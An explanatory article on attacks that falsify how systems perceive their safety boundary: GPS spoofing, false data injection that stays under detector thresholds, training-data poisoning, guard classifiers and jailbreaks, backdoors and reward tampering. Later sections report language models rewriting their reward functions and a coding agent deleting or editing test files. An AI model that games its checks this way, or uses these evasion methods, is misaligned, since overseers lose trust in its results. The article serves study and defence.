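# Attacks on how a system perceives its safety boundary

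## What is a safety boundary, and how does a system know where it is?

A safety boundary is the line between the states, actions or outputs of a system that count as safe and those that do not. For a pressurised tank it is a maximum pressure, for an aircraft a minimum clearance above the ground, and for a chatbot a written description of what the model may not help with. A machine relies on safety signals, which are any inputs that show where it is relative to its boundary, because it does not observe the boundary directly. These signals include sensor readings, classifier scores, alarms and the labels in training data.

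Someone who falsifies those signals can make a system treat a dangerous situation as safe, or a safe one as dangerous, without changing anything else, including the policy (the rule or trained model that chooses the system's actions). Researchers have studied such attacks on industrial controllers, aircraft, cars, reinforcement learning agents (programs that learn by trial and reward) and the classifiers that guard AI models. These fields use different terms, but the systems have a common structure.

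### From the world to the response

A system checks where it is relative to its safety boundary through a chain of steps. A sensor or other source turns part of the world's condition into a signal. From its signals, the system computes a state estimate (its best guess at its true condition) or a single score. It compares the result with the boundary, then responds or does nothing. The safety monitor is the component that reads safety signals and can warn, block or shut down.

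The emergency shutdown of a process plant is the simplest case. *Safety Instrumented Systems* (Lundteigen, 2026) describes a standard function that protects a tank. A dedicated transmitter measures the pressure and sends it to a logic solver, an industrial computer that compares the reading with a preset "high high" value. If the reading is above that value, the logic solver sends a command to a solenoid, and a shutdown valve closes. Exceeding a lower "high" value only raises an alarm for the operators. The system does hardly any estimation because it uses the reading itself as the estimate.

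Plants keep this protection separate from the system that controls pressure in normal operation, so that one fault does not disable both. Britain's Health and Safety Executive (HSE) asks for this independence, and counts the operator as part of the safety system wherever the response depends on a person. It typically assumes that an operator fails to take the right action one time in ten, which may improve to one in a hundred with exceptional care over alarms and training.

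An aircraft's terrain warning system relies more on estimation. Before 1975, the world's commercial jets had about eight accidents a year in which a crew unknowingly flew a controllable aircraft into the ground, according to the US Federal Aviation Administration's guidance *Airworthiness Criteria for the Installation Approval* (2000). Warning equipment introduced in the mid-1970s cut the rate dramatically, and later versions look ahead along the flight path. They take horizontal position from GPS or the navigation computer and height from an altimeter or similar source, then compare the aircraft's estimated position with a stored digital terrain map to determine whether to sound an alert. A "caution" calls for the crew's immediate awareness and a "warning" for immediate action, but the system leaves the response to the pilots. The stored map is as much a safety signal as the GPS position,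 because an error in either would shift the apparent distance to the ground.

*Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) describes how researchers protected Anthropic's models with guard classifiers, which are models that judge whether another model's inputs or outputs are harmful. The researchers first wrote plain-language rules that, for instance, permitted explaining the properties of household chemicals but not purifying restricted chemicals. They then had a language model generate examples of permitted and prohibited content, and trained the classifiers on them. While the chatbot writes, the output classifier recomputes, after every word fragment, how likely the complete answer is to be harmful. If that score passes a threshold, the system stops the answer. A chatbot has no sensors in the ordinary sense, so the text serves as the sensor reading and the score as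 the estimate. The written rules affect the running system only through the training examples, so the system enforces the boundary the classifier learned from those examples.

### Three ways to write a boundary down

Control engineers describe a system's condition by a list of numbers x, such as a position and a speed, and define a function h that turns the list into one number. The safe set is then

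{x : h(x) ≥ 0},

in words, all the conditions in which h is not negative. *Tunable Real-Time Safety Filters via Set-Based Control Barrier Functions* (2025) treats h as a continuous safety margin, positive where the system is safe and negative where it has broken the constraint. Being safe at one moment is not enough. *Control Barrier Functions* (2019), a standard reference, frames safety as never leaving the set.

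An example from Arnström and Teixeira (2024), in *Stealthy Deactivation of Safety Filters*, shows why h is rarely just a distance. An object moves along a line and must not pass the point zero. It can speed up or brake by at most one unit. With position x₁ (negative before the point) and speed x₂, the margin is

h(x) = −2x₁ − x₂².

This equals zero when the remaining distance is x₂²/2, the stopping distance under full braking. So the boundary is the last place where the object can still brake in time, and it moves back as the object goes faster. When the object is two units short of the point, the margin is 3 at speed 1 and zero at speed 2.

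Safe reinforcement learning uses a budget instead. In the formulation that Jiang, Zhu and Kong (2026), in *Safe-RULE*, adopt, each step carries a reward and a cost label, a number that records how unsafe the step was. The learner looks for the policy π that solves

maximise J_r(π) subject to J_c(π) ≤ κ.

J_r is the expected total reward and J_c the expected total cost, with later steps counting for less, and κ is the cost limit. The goal is to find the policy with the highest expected reward among those whose expected cost stays within the limit. This is a weaker guarantee than never leaving a safe set. Ignoring discounting, a policy that incurs no cost in nine runs out of ten and a cost of 100 in the tenth satisfies a limit of 10. The boundary here also separates acceptable policies from unacceptable ones, whereas h separates safe states from unsafe ones, and the learner locates it from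 the cost labels.

For a classifier the boundary is a threshold τ on a score s:

treat x as unsafe if s(x) > τ.

For Sharma and colleagues' output classifier, s is the estimated probability that the full answer will be harmful, given the text so far. This formula is the simplest of these but the least well founded, because nothing ties a classifier's score to actual harm the way the laws of motion fix the stopping distance in the braking example. The score may depart from the written rules in cases nobody has tested.

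### What a guarantee assumes

A safety filter is a safety monitor in a control system that replaces a dangerous command with a safe one. *Learning Reachability-Based Safety Representations for Real-Time Robot Navigation* (2026) describes the filter as changing the proposed command only as much as the safety condition requires, whatever controller produced it. Designers often build filters from control barrier functions, which are margins h chosen so that some permitted command always keeps the system inside the safe set. Such a filter mathematically guarantees that the system stays inside that set, even when the policy is an unpredictable learned model.

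The guarantee, however, depends on two conditions. First, the safe set must exclude every state that counts as a failure; otherwise, staying inside it does not ensure physical safety. Second, the state must be estimated correctly. Arnström and Teixeira point out that an attacker cannot make a filtered system unsafe as long as this condition holds. The filter receives only an estimate of the true state. An algorithm forms this estimate by predicting the next state from a model of the system, then correcting the prediction according to the gap between the expected and actual readings, so false readings change the estimate.

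In the braking example, suppose the object is two units from the forbidden point at speed 2. Its true margin is zero, so only full braking will stop it in time. If the estimate puts it half a unit further back, the perceived margin (the distance from the boundary as computed from the estimate) is 1. Under the rule that Arnström and Teixeira use in their example, the filter would then accept braking at half strength. The filter has calculated correctly, because half strength is safe for the state it received. "The filter never passes an unsafe command" therefore means only that it never passes a command that is unsafe for the estimated state.

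### Where to put the threshold

Even when no one has tampered with its signals, a monitor makes two kinds of mistake. A missed danger (false negative) is an unsafe case classified as safe, and a false alarm (false positive) is a safe case classified as unsafe. When the signal is imperfect, some safe cases look worse than some unsafe ones, so no threshold separates them all. Making the monitor stricter catches more dangers but raises more false alarms, and making it laxer does the reverse.

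*An Inline Control Architecture for Language Models in Intelligent Transportation Systems* (2026) reports one such choice. The designers capped false alarms at 3% of harmless inputs to a language model used in road traffic systems. At a threshold of 0.42, their classifier raised false alarms on 2.7% of harmless inputs and missed 2.0% of harmful ones. Because harmless requests are usually far more common, similar error rates can produce very different numbers of errors. If one request in a thousand were harmful, then out of 100,000 requests the classifier would block 98 harmful ones, miss two, and block about 2,700 harmless ones. This is why chatbot developers work with much smaller false-alarm rates. Sharma and colleagues' system refused over 95% of test jailbreaks (prompts written to get round a model's safeguards), compared with 14% without classifiers, and raised refusals of real requests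 by 0.38 percentage points.

The share of attacks a defence blocks means little unless we also know how much harmless traffic it blocks. One guard model in *0%, 45%, or 99%* (2026) blocked 99 of 100 harmful prompts, but the paper notes that a defence that blocked everything would produce the same figure.

Moving the threshold reduces one kind of error but increases the other, so reducing both requires a better signal. Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, compared an older pair of classifiers, which scored inputs and outputs separately, with a newer one that scored each output in the context of its input. They set both systems to refuse 0.1% of a collection of ordinary conversations. Human testers then found 13 serious vulnerabilities in 695,000 queries to the older system and two in 226,000 to the newer. The newer system's rate was about half the older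 one's, but the comparison is uncertain because testers found only two vulnerabilities in the newer system.

The harm a false alarm does also depends on how the system responds to it. In a later two-stage design by Cunningham and colleagues, a first classifier that uses little compute sends about 10% of traffic to a more accurate second one. Refusing 10% of traffic would have made the product unusable, but a first-stage flag only triggers the second check.

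In physical systems, a false alarm can be dangerous. Lundteigen observes that the safe state differs between systems: an oil and gas facility should shut down, a nuclear plant must keep its cooling water running, and an aircraft must keep flying to an airport. An airbag that fires without a crash can make the driver lose control. Aviation rules therefore limit both false alerts and missed ones. FAA guidance from 2000 caps the probability that an undetected fault will cause a false terrain alert at one in 10,000 per flight hour, and sets the same cap for unannounced failures to alert. Under the FAA's *Terrain Awareness and Warning Systems (TAWS)* (2017), either counts as a "major" failure in the two higher classes of equipment. The right setting is still an open engineering question. RTCA (2024), a body that writes aviation standards, asked its committee whether one alert could be made more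 sensitive to early descents, such as those caused by a wrongly set altimeter, without adding to nuisance alerts.

The tests that check the signals involve the same tradeoff. An anomaly detector raises an alarm when a reading differs from its predicted value by more than δ. With a small δ, the detector catches small discrepancies but also reacts to ordinary noise. Engineers therefore make δ large enough to tolerate some noise, and a false reading within δ of the predicted value raises no alarm.

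### Faults, spoofing and poisoning

Safety engineers have long designed for signals that fail by accident. The devices Lundteigen calls "fail-safe" move to their safe state when they lose power or a sensor signal. A transmitter that detects its own fault may send a reading outside the valid range, so that the logic solver can recognise it as unreliable. These designs work because the fault can be detected from a missing signal or an impossible value, but they also cause more unnecessary shutdowns.

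Spoofing means supplying false signals to a system while it is running, and the system may not detect them. The FAA's pilot guide, reproduced in RNT Foundation's *Updated GNSS Interference Resource Guide* (2026), distinguishes spoofing from jamming in satellite navigation. Jamming stops a receiver from acquiring or tracking the genuine signals. A spoofer transmits imitations that the receiver may track instead, which can produce a false position or time. Spoofing GPS is easier because, according to the FAA's *GPS Interference*, the civil signals are weak and carry no authentication, and most devices "blindly trust" what they receive.

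Poisoning happens earlier, when the attacker corrupts the data from which a system learns, for example by marking dangerous steps with a cost of zero. The system's readings are then accurate, but what it has learned about safety is wrong. NIST (2025), the US standards institute, classifies attacks on machine learning by features that include the stage of the system's life and the attacker's goals, capabilities and knowledge.

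A threat model is a statement of those last three. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (2019) treats it as part of any defence, because without one, experiments often cannot refute a claim of security. The threat model also determines which evidence counts. For example, the FAA's limit of one in 10,000 covers undetected equipment failures, so a receiver that meets it may still follow a spoofed signal. According to *Towards Safe World Models* (2026), results against random corruption are not evidence of robustness against an adversary who adapts. A test of one fixed disturbance against one fixed defence is not such evidence either.

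Jiang and colleagues use a threat model in which the attacker inserts false recordings into the training data and leaves the rest clean. In their experiments, the false recordings make up 5% or 15% of the total. They assume the defender already knows which recordings are false, and their repair method starts from that list. The results therefore do not apply to an operator who suspects poisoning but cannot identify the false recordings.

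## How does falsifying the boundary differ from attacking the policy?

An attacker can make a machine do something dangerous by changing its policy, which is how it decides, or by changing the information it decides from. Reprogramming a braking controller so that it never brakes hard is an attack on the policy. Feeding an unmodified controller a false position falsifies the boundary as the controller perceives it. The resulting crashes may look the same from outside, but the reprogrammed controller needs new software, while the unmodified one needs a reliable position signal.

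### A counterfactual test

An investigator can tell the two apart by replacing the false signals with true ones from the moment the falsification began, while keeping the policy and any safety monitor as the attack left them. If the system then behaves safely, the attack worked through the signals.

In symbols, let π be the software that decides (policy and monitor together), z the true signals and z′ the false ones. In an attack on the signals,

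(π, z′) is unsafe, but (π, z) is safe.

An attack on the policy or monitor replaces π with an altered version π′, and then

(π′, z) is unsafe, but (π, z) is safe.

In the earlier braking example, a false position led the filter to accept braking at half strength. Given the true position, the same filter requires full braking. If the attacker had instead edited the filter to accept half-strength braking everywhere, it would have done so even when given the true position.

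The swap must restore the true position while the object can still stop. After that, no controller can save it, and the test would wrongly point to the policy. Even with the right timing, an unsafe result has several possible causes. *Manipulating Reinforcement Learning* (Huang and Zhu, 2020) sorts attacks on learning agents by whether they target the agent's observations, its cost signals, its actions or the agent itself. If an attacker alters commands on their way to the motors, the system can be unsafe even though the signals are true and the policy is sound. So an unsafe result shows only that false signals were not the whole problem.

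Poisoning needs a version of the test that goes back to training. Huang and Zhu (2019), in *Deceptive Reinforcement Learning Under Adversarial Manipulations on Cost Signals*, study Q-learning, an algorithm that keeps an estimate Q(i, a) of the long-run cost of taking action a in state i. After each step, the learner moves that estimate towards

c(i, a) + β min_b Q(j, b),

which is the cost it has just received plus the discounted cost of the best action b in the next state j. The attacker replaces c with a false cost c′ and changes nothing else. Huang and Zhu proved that the algorithm still converges if the false costs are bounded and stay the same for the same state and action. The learning works as designed, but it can settle on the wrong policy. Accurate readings will not make that agent safe once it is in use, whereas true cost labels and a second training run would remove the effect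 of the attack. Anyone applying the test therefore has to say what they are holding fixed: the learning algorithm or the finished policy.

### What, when and in which direction

Attacks that falsify a safety boundary differ in what they falsify, whether they happen in training or in operation, and whether they make danger look safe or safe conditions look dangerous. An attacker can falsify a reading, which misstates the condition of the world, or a learned rule, which puts the boundary itself in the wrong place. An attacker can also falsify the report to a human operator. The machine's own judgement may still be correct in that case, but the operator sees something else, which matters wherever the safety response depends on that operator.

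| Example | What the attacker falsifies | When | Direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| A false GPS position puts an aircraft farther from a mountain than it is | Reading | Operation | Danger looks safe |
| Radio signals create a nearby aircraft that does not exist | Reading | Operation | Safety looks dangerous |
| Training data give dangerous steps a cost of zero | Learned rule | Training | Danger looks safe |
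| Training messages teach a filter that ordinary words indicate spam | Learned rule | Training | Safety looks dangerous |
| A control-room screen shows normal pressure while the pressure rises | Report to a human | Operation | Danger looks safe |

The categories can overlap. A position error that moves an aircraft away from one mountain on the map may move it towards another, so a single false signal can cause both a missed danger and a false alarm. If people label training data from what a screen shows them, a false report on that screen can also lead the system to learn a false rule.

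### How published taxonomies divide the field

Researchers have classified attacks by timing and direction for two decades. In *Can Machine Learning Be Secure?*, Barreno, Nelson and colleagues (2006) called an attack "causative" if it alters training and "exploratory" if it does not. They also distinguished attacks on integrity from attacks on availability, using the example of an intrusion detector that classifies network traffic as normal or hostile. An integrity attack gets an intrusion classified as normal, while an availability attack causes so many missed intrusions and false alarms that the detector becomes useless and its administrators may have to switch it off.

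That version matches the direction of an attack only loosely, because availability covered both missed dangers and false alarms. *The security of machine learning* (Barreno, Nelson and colleagues, 2010) tied availability mainly to false alarms. Its example is a merchant who wants a security system to block customers from reaching a competitor's web store.

"Exploratory" is also broader than spoofing, since it includes probing a classifier to learn what it lets through, which need not involve a false signal. Training and operation can also overlap. An online learner keeps training on the data it receives in use, so a false input becomes part of its training data. Barreno and colleagues warned that gradual attacks of this sort may be hard to detect.

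NIST uses the word "availability" differently from the 2010 scheme. The 2025 edition of NIST's *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues) defines an availability attack as one that disrupts other users' timely and reliable access to a service, and an integrity attack as one that makes the system produce the predictions the attacker wants. A few deliberately caused false alarms would therefore be an integrity violation for NIST but an availability violation under the 2010 scheme.

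Vassilev and colleagues also distinguish data poisoning from model poisoning, in which the attacker controls the model's parameters. This distinction is close to the one between falsifying a boundary and attacking a policy, but it applies to training. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Hamin, 2026), a draft successor to the 2025 edition, keeps its main criteria for classifying attacks. According to NIST (2026), the draft focuses on agentic systems, in which a model takes actions as well as producing answers, and is open for comment until 18 December 2026.

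Work on reinforcement learning distinguishes more directly between attacks on signals and attacks on the policy. *Enhancing Security in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025), a survey, groups attacks by whether they target the state, the reward, the action or the model. Most attacks perturb the state, and relatively few target rewards or actions.

Many of these attacks exploit a design flaw that MITRE's public catalogue of software and hardware weaknesses lists as *CWE-807*, "Reliance on Untrusted Inputs in a Security Decision". A protection mechanism has this flaw if it depends on an input that an untrusted party can modify to bypass it. In one of the entry's examples, a medical records program skips the password check if a value stored in the visitor's own browser marks the visitor as already logged in. The password check itself works, and the program would ask for a password if the true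 value were restored, so under the counterfactual test, this is an attack on a signal.

CWE-807 leads more directly to a repair than the classifications by Barreno and colleagues and by NIST, because it classifies a designer's mistake rather than what attackers do. MITRE advises developers to identify every input that a security decision uses and, where they can, to stop relying on the ones outsiders submit. Where sensitive data must stay with the user, MITRE recommends encryption and an authentication code, which is a tag, computed with a secret key, that exposes later changes. For physical sensors, such a code solves only part of the problem, because a GPS receiver that has accepted a false position will attach a valid tag to it.

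The definition of CWE-807 describes getting past a protection, which suggests making danger look safe, but the class also includes attacks that make safe conditions look dangerous. OpenCVE (2025) lists under it a flaw in TCAS II, the system that warns pilots of nearby aircraft and tells them how to avoid a collision. False position signals can put non-existent aircraft on the display and may trigger an unwanted avoidance command. The entry gives no mitigation, but according to it, exploitation outside a laboratory is unlikely and US authorities had received no reports of any. GCVE's *Common Weakness Enumeration* also includes a 2026 flaw in the AI agent software OpenClaw, whose permission check relied on tool identities that an attacker could fake, which suppressed the prompts for dangerous tools.

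### Hard cases

The test is hard to apply to a jailbreak prompt because the prompt is the text the attacker actually sent, not a false report of some other text, so there is no true signal to restore. Vassilev and colleagues put jailbreaks in a separate category, "misuse enablement", for attacks that get around an owner's restrictions on how people may use a system.

The test works better when applied to a guard classifier's score than to the prompt. Suppose the guard scores a disguised request as harmless and the chatbot answers it. If the correct score would have blocked the answer, the attack worked by falsifying the guard's judgement. A chatbot without a separate guard has no such score to correct, because the same model refuses requests and writes answers. A jailbreak of that chatbot exploits a weakness in the policy, even though the attacker has not changed the model's parameters.

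When one altered observation feeds both the policy and the monitor, restoring the true observation corrects both, so it does not show which one's error mattered. Engineers can instead restore it for one component at a time. If the monitor blocks the dangerous command when it receives the true image and the policy still receives the false one, then a separate, trustworthy sensor for the monitor would have been enough. Engineers often cannot separate the two this way when an attack targets the observations of a safe reinforcement learning agent, because the trained policy handles both the task and the safety limit. A false signal can also corrupt the agent's reward as well as its observations. Huang and Zhu describe a drone whose reward depends on its GPS distance from a destination, so spoofed GPS corrupts the reward it learns from.

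Backdoor poisoning can mislead anyone who runs the test only once. The attacker trains a model to misbehave whenever a certain pattern appears, and later adds that pattern to the model's inputs. The poisoned model behaves safely without the pattern, so the input seems to be the cause. But a clean model would behave safely even with the pattern present. In the earlier notation, (π′, z′) is unsafe while (π′, z) and (π, z′) are both safe. Either cleaning the inputs or replacing the model would stop the attack, but only replacing the model removes the hidden behaviour.

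Reward tampering differs in that the agent itself corrupts the process that rewards it. Everitt, Hutter and colleagues (2019), in *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning*, distinguish tampering with the reward function, the program that computes the reward, from tampering with the information that program receives. In their example of tampering with the information, an agent on a grid earns reward for the diamonds it observes in a goal area. The agent can add a fake diamond to its own view by visiting a certain tile. It earns the most reward by covering its whole view with fake diamonds and then going to the goal area.

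As in spoofing, the reward function here receives false information, but the test gives a different result. If someone clears the lens without changing the policy, the agent goes back for more fake diamonds. The policy produces the false signal, so a lasting repair has to change what the agent has reason to do. One proposal that Everitt and colleagues analyse is to base the reward on the agent's belief about the true state, formed from everything it has observed so far. They do not expect isolating or encrypting the reward process to work indefinitely against more capable agents.

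They also note that an agent that shares its observations with the reward function has some reason to keep them accurate, since it may need them to act. Giving the reward function its own sensor removes that reason. Separate sensors make an outside attacker's job harder, so defending against one threat can weaken the defense against the other.

In experiments, language models have tampered with reward functions and test files at low rates. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026) reviews 2024 work by Denison and colleagues, who trained models on a series of tasks that were increasingly easy to exploit. Some models then rewrote their own reward functions, in under 1% of cases, and harmlessness training did not eliminate the behaviour. The review rates the evidence "weakly plausible" because the rates were low and the conditions artificial.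 *EvilGenie* (2025) tested three commercial coding agents. On one group of problems, one agent deleted the test file 3.4% of the time and modified it 0.7% of the time, while the other two did neither.

Much of what researchers call reward hacking involves no tampering. *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents* (2026) placed models in small text-based worlds with a reward they could observe and a hidden one that reflected the true safety objective. Frontier models scored well on the observed reward but failed the hidden objective. The observed reward was an incomplete statement of what the designers wanted, and nobody had falsified it, so there was no true signal to restore.

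Malware can also rewrite the logic of a safety controller, a capability that attackers built into TRITON. Suppose the pressure transmitter reports correctly and the plant's ordinary control system works as before, but the altered controller no longer closes the valve. Restoring the true signal would change nothing, because the controller already receives it. By the test, this is an attack on the deciding software, although its target is the monitor and not the policy. Reinstalling the controller's logic repairs it. If the malware also sends false normal readings to the control room, that part of the attack does falsify a signal, and the test is then whether an operator who saw the true pressure would have shut the plant down.

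### Systems without separate parts

These answers all depend on telling signal, policy and monitor apart. A driving system trained end to end may use a single neural network to turn camera images into steering commands. It need not contain an explicit position estimate, a margin h or an alarm, so there may be no identifiable point where perception ends and decision begins. Language models have a related problem. Vassilev and colleagues explain that these models receive data and instructions through the same channel, so a sentence in a document can act as a command. A critic could reasonably say that in such systems "deceiving the perception" and "attacking the policy" describe the same event.

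The distinction is still useful in practice because engineers can replace either the inputs or the parameters, even in a single network. If the existing network is safe when given true inputs, they can keep it and protect or cross-check the inputs. If it is still unsafe, buying new sensors would waste money, and the engineers need to retrain the network or look for a fault further along, such as in the motors.

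This reply is convincing for a spoofed GPS signal or a hijacked camera feed, but less so for small, carefully chosen changes to a physical object. Vassilev and colleagues cite stop signs that attackers altered so that image classifiers mistook them for speed limit signs. A clean sign restores the correct behaviour, so the test locates the fault in the input. But a carmaker cannot keep every road sign clean, and a human driver would probably still have recognised the altered one, so improving the classifier is likely to be more useful. The test identifies the route an attack took, but the choice of repair also depends on which parts the defender controls.

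## How can false readings make a safety filter approve a dangerous action?

Engineers add a safety filter when they cannot verify the controller itself, for instance because it is a neural network or a person. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (Hobbs, Mote and colleagues, 2021) describes a May 2016 flight in which a student pilot lost consciousness in a hard turn and the F-16 dropped more than 9,000 feet in under ten seconds. Its automatic ground collision avoidance system levelled the wings, pulled up and recovered the aircraft less than 3,000 feet above the ground.

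That system leaves the pilot's commands unchanged until a collision is imminent, then substitutes a fixed manoeuvre. The filters that Arnström and Teixeira studied intervene more gradually. Both designs depend on an estimate of the machine's state, so false readings can make either respond wrongly.

### How the filter picks a command

The filter needs a rule for which commands are safe at each moment. In the 1940s the mathematician Nagumo found that a system stays in a safe set {x : h(x) ≥ 0} if and only if the margin h is not shrinking whenever the system is on the edge of the set, where h = 0. This means ḣ ≥ 0 on the edge, where ḣ is the rate at which h changes.

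Nagumo's condition is awkward to build into a controller because it applies only when the system is exactly on the boundary of the safe set. Some later researchers required that the safety margin h never decrease (ḣ ≥ 0) anywhere in the safe set, but *Control Barrier Functions* points out that this is stricter than necessary. A vehicle approaching a wall would have to brake fully from any distance, because any other command would let its margin shrink.

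Control barrier functions relax the requirement. The version that Ames, Xu and colleagues (2016), in *Control Barrier Function Based Quadratic Programs for Safety Critical Systems*, developed with cars in view leads to the condition

ḣ(x, u) ≥ −α(h(x)),

where u is the command and α is an increasing function with α(0) = 0. The margin may shrink, but the permitted rate of shrinking falls to zero as the margin does. The function h is a control barrier function if at least one available command satisfies this condition at every state in the safe set. The designer also chooses α. A steep α lets the system come close to the edge before the filter intervenes abruptly, while a shallow one makes it intervene earlier and more gently.

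Usually many commands satisfy the condition, and the filter chooses the one closest to the controller's desired command, u_des:

minimise ‖u − u_des‖² subject to ḣ(x, u) ≥ −α(h(x)).

If the desired command satisfies the safety condition, the filter passes it unchanged. Otherwise, the filter outputs a command at the limit of what the condition allows. This leaves no margin, so an error in the limit causes an error in the command.

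### A vehicle in the wrong place

The braking example from the first section shows the size of this effect. Hobbs and colleagues use it to teach filter design, and Arnström and Teixeira used it to test their attack. The moving object, here a vehicle, has position x₁ and speed x₂, and the command u is its acceleration, from −1 (full braking) to 1. Position changes at the rate x₂ and speed at the rate u, so the margin h = −2x₁ − x₂² changes at the rate

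ḣ = −2x₂ − 2x₂u = −2x₂(1 + u).

With α(h) = 2h, the condition becomes −2x₂(1 + u) ≥ −2h. For a vehicle moving forward, this simplifies to

u ≤ h/x₂ − 1.

Suppose the vehicle is at −0.5 with speed 0.8, but the system estimates its position as −0.9.

| | True state | Estimated state |
|---|---|---|
| Position x₁ | −0.5 | −0.9 |
| Speed x₂ | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| Margin h | 0.36 | 1.16 |
| Permitted commands | u ≤ −0.55 | u ≤ 0.45 |

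At its true position, the vehicle must brake at more than half strength. If the controller commands full acceleration, the filter reduces the command only to 0.45, so the vehicle speeds up. After about 0.15 seconds at that acceleration, the true margin reaches zero, and after that even full braking cannot stop the vehicle before the forbidden point. An error in speed has a similar effect. If the position is correct but the estimated speed is 0.6, the filter would permit any command up to about 0.07, which allows the vehicle to coast.

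Arnström and Teixeira call this "deactivation", a slightly misleading term because the filter keeps running. Let U(x) be the set of commands that satisfy the filter's condition at state x. An estimate x̂ of the true state x deactivates the filter if some command is in U(x̂) but not in U(x). In the example, every command above −0.55 and up to 0.45 fits that description.

The definition is also broad. Near the edge of the safe set, almost any optimistic estimate satisfies it, including one that is off by a little ordinary noise. Not every command in the gap causes harm. The vehicle above needs 0.32 units to stop under full braking and has 0.5 available, so it could brake slightly too gently for a moment and still stop in time.

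Errors are dangerous when they are large or keep growing. If the position estimate were always wrong by 0.4, the filter would still stop the vehicle at an estimated position at or before zero, so the vehicle would overshoot by at most 0.4, whereas a growing error sets no limit on the overshoot.

### Errors too small to raise an alarm

A large, sudden error should trigger the anomaly detector, because the residual (the gap between a reading and its predicted value) would exceed the threshold δ.

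Power engineers have used tests like this since the 1970s. A grid's control centre estimates the state of the network from many meter readings, then computes what each meter would show if that estimate were right. If the actual readings differ too much in total from the computed ones, the control centre looks for bad readings and removes them. Engineers set the threshold for this total difference based on the false-alarm probability they will accept.

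Liu, Ning and Reiter (2009), in *False data injection attacks against state estimation in electric power grids*, showed that someone who knows the network's layout can falsify several readings without increasing the residual. The false readings agree with one another and describe a possible but untrue state of the grid. The test misses them because it assumes that bad readings disagree with the rest, which is reasonable for a broken meter.

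*False Data Injection Attacks against State Estimation in Electric Power Grids* (2011), the longer journal version, simulated the attack on standard test networks. The largest had 300 nodes and 1,122 meters, and in most cases an attacker needed to control only 10 meters to put a chosen false value into one part of the estimate. According to the paper, a real attack would also require access to meters that are often in protected substations, and knowledge of the grid's current configuration, which changes often and which normally only control centres hold. The simulations used a linear approximation that is less accurate for large grids, and experienced operators might notice that something was wrong.

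Liu and colleagues also studied a version of the attack that exploits the small measurement errors the test tolerates. Arnström and Teixeira exploited the same kind of tolerance, but in a moving system, where small errors can accumulate. Their simulated vehicle started at rest 1.75 units before the forbidden point, and its controller always commanded full acceleration. Every false reading stayed within the detector's tolerance of 0.001. During the three-second simulation, the estimated state remained inside the safe set while the vehicle left that set and passed the forbidden point.

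In a repeat of the simulation with errors of the same size in random directions, the filter continued to protect the vehicle. Random errors largely cancel out, while errors that all raise the perceived margin add up. The size of an error is therefore a poor guide to the harm it can do, and a detector that measures only size cannot distinguish the two cases. The vehicle also left the safe set sooner when the attacker could falsify readings of both position and speed than when the system measured position alone.

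Two features of this example favoured the attacker. The estimator gave the readings a lot of weight because it assumed their noise variance was a thousand times smaller than that of its motion model. Also, nothing in the vehicle's motion makes an old error die away, so if the speed estimate is slightly wrong, the position estimate drifts further off every second. Stafström, Arnström and colleagues (2026) proved in *Peak Bounds for the Estimation Error under Sensor Attacks* that if an attacker controls all the sensors of a linear system that is not stable by itself, the estimation error can grow without limit and never trigger a detector that checks only size. They recommend stabilising such a system with a local controller that does not depend on the exposed readings.

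### Checking which way the errors point

The attack's consistency also makes it detectable. For every reading, Arnström and Teixeira calculate how the resulting correction to the estimate affects the perceived margin. They scale this effect to give a score, where 1 is the largest increase that a residual at the detector's limit could produce and −1 is the largest decrease. Ordinary noise makes the score positive about as often as negative, whereas their attack kept it at 1 throughout.

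Their test averages the score over the last quarter of a second and raises an alarm if the average exceeds 0.9. In the simulation, it detected the attack after about 0.2 seconds and raised no alarm for the random errors. Most of that delay comes from the averaging, because perfect scores have to fill nine tenths of the window before the average passes 0.9.

The direction test is an easy and sensible addition to a size test, but one simulation is weak evidence for it. The attack was not designed to avoid the direction test, and an attacker who knew about the test might accept a slower drift to get a lower score. Engineers could respond by lowering the threshold, but errors not caused by an attack can also point persistently towards safety. For example, a vehicle with slightly dragging brakes would always be a little farther back than its model predicted. The simulation does not show how many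 false alarms such errors would cause.

Other work tries to make small biases easier to detect. In *Stealthy bias injection attack detection based on Kullback-Leibler divergence*, Dong and Teixeira (2026) choose how strongly the estimator responds to each reading so that the least detectable attack of a given impact becomes easier to detect. They found that the Kalman filter, the standard estimator for noisy linear systems, is already the best choice at the moment an attack begins, but developed other designs for the period that follows.

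### How large a buffer would be enough?

A designer could also allow for errors in the state estimate by keeping the system farther from the safety boundary. Control engineers already do this for ordinary measurement error, although *Safety Under State Uncertainty* (2025) notes that most work on making barrier functions robust assumes the filter has the true state. As an exception, Cosner, Singletary and colleagues derived a safety condition for imperfect state estimates in *Measurement-Robust Control Barrier Functions* (2021) and tested it on a Segway that estimated its state with a stereo camera.

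A buffer of this kind is reliable only while the estimation error stays within the bound used to size it. Stafström and colleagues calculated two bounds on this error for a simple simulated system with two state variables. The error could not exceed about 1.22 in normal operation, but it could reach about 19.37, or sixteen times as much, under an attack that stayed below the detector's threshold.

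The larger figure has two parts:

9.97 × 0.5 + 8.36 × 1.72 ≈ 19.4.

Here 0.5 is the largest ordinary disturbance and 1.72 is the detector's threshold. The second term, about 14.4, is the error the attacker can add by pushing the estimate within the detector's tolerance. The first term, about 5, is the error that ordinary disturbances can cause once the attacker has cut the estimator off from its true readings. The first term alone is four times the normal bound, so even an extremely strict detector would not bring the error under attack down to its normal level in this system.

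They then simulated a filter with each buffer. With the normal buffer, the filter kept the system safe against ordinary disturbances, but false readings steered it to the unsafe state that the controller was aiming for. The disturbances in that run were random, so the attack succeeded without the worst case that the bound allows for. With the larger buffer, the system stayed safe with and without the attack. However, the larger buffer reduces performance, because it grows in proportion to the bound, and a system that must stay sixteen times farther from its boundary may not be able to do its job.

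Lowering the detector's threshold can partly solve this problem. In this example, Stafström and colleagues set the threshold just high enough that ordinary disturbances never cause a false alarm. They proved that with such a threshold, the calculated bound under attack is never smaller than the normal bound, and the two are equal only in a rare special case. A guarantee based on the normal bound therefore usually requires a lower threshold, which allows some false alarms. The number may be tolerable, because in many of the 1,000 random systems they simulated, lowering the threshold by a quarter did not significantly increase false alarms. They also designed estimators that limit the influence of false readings. These brought the two bounds closer together but typically increased the error in normal operation.

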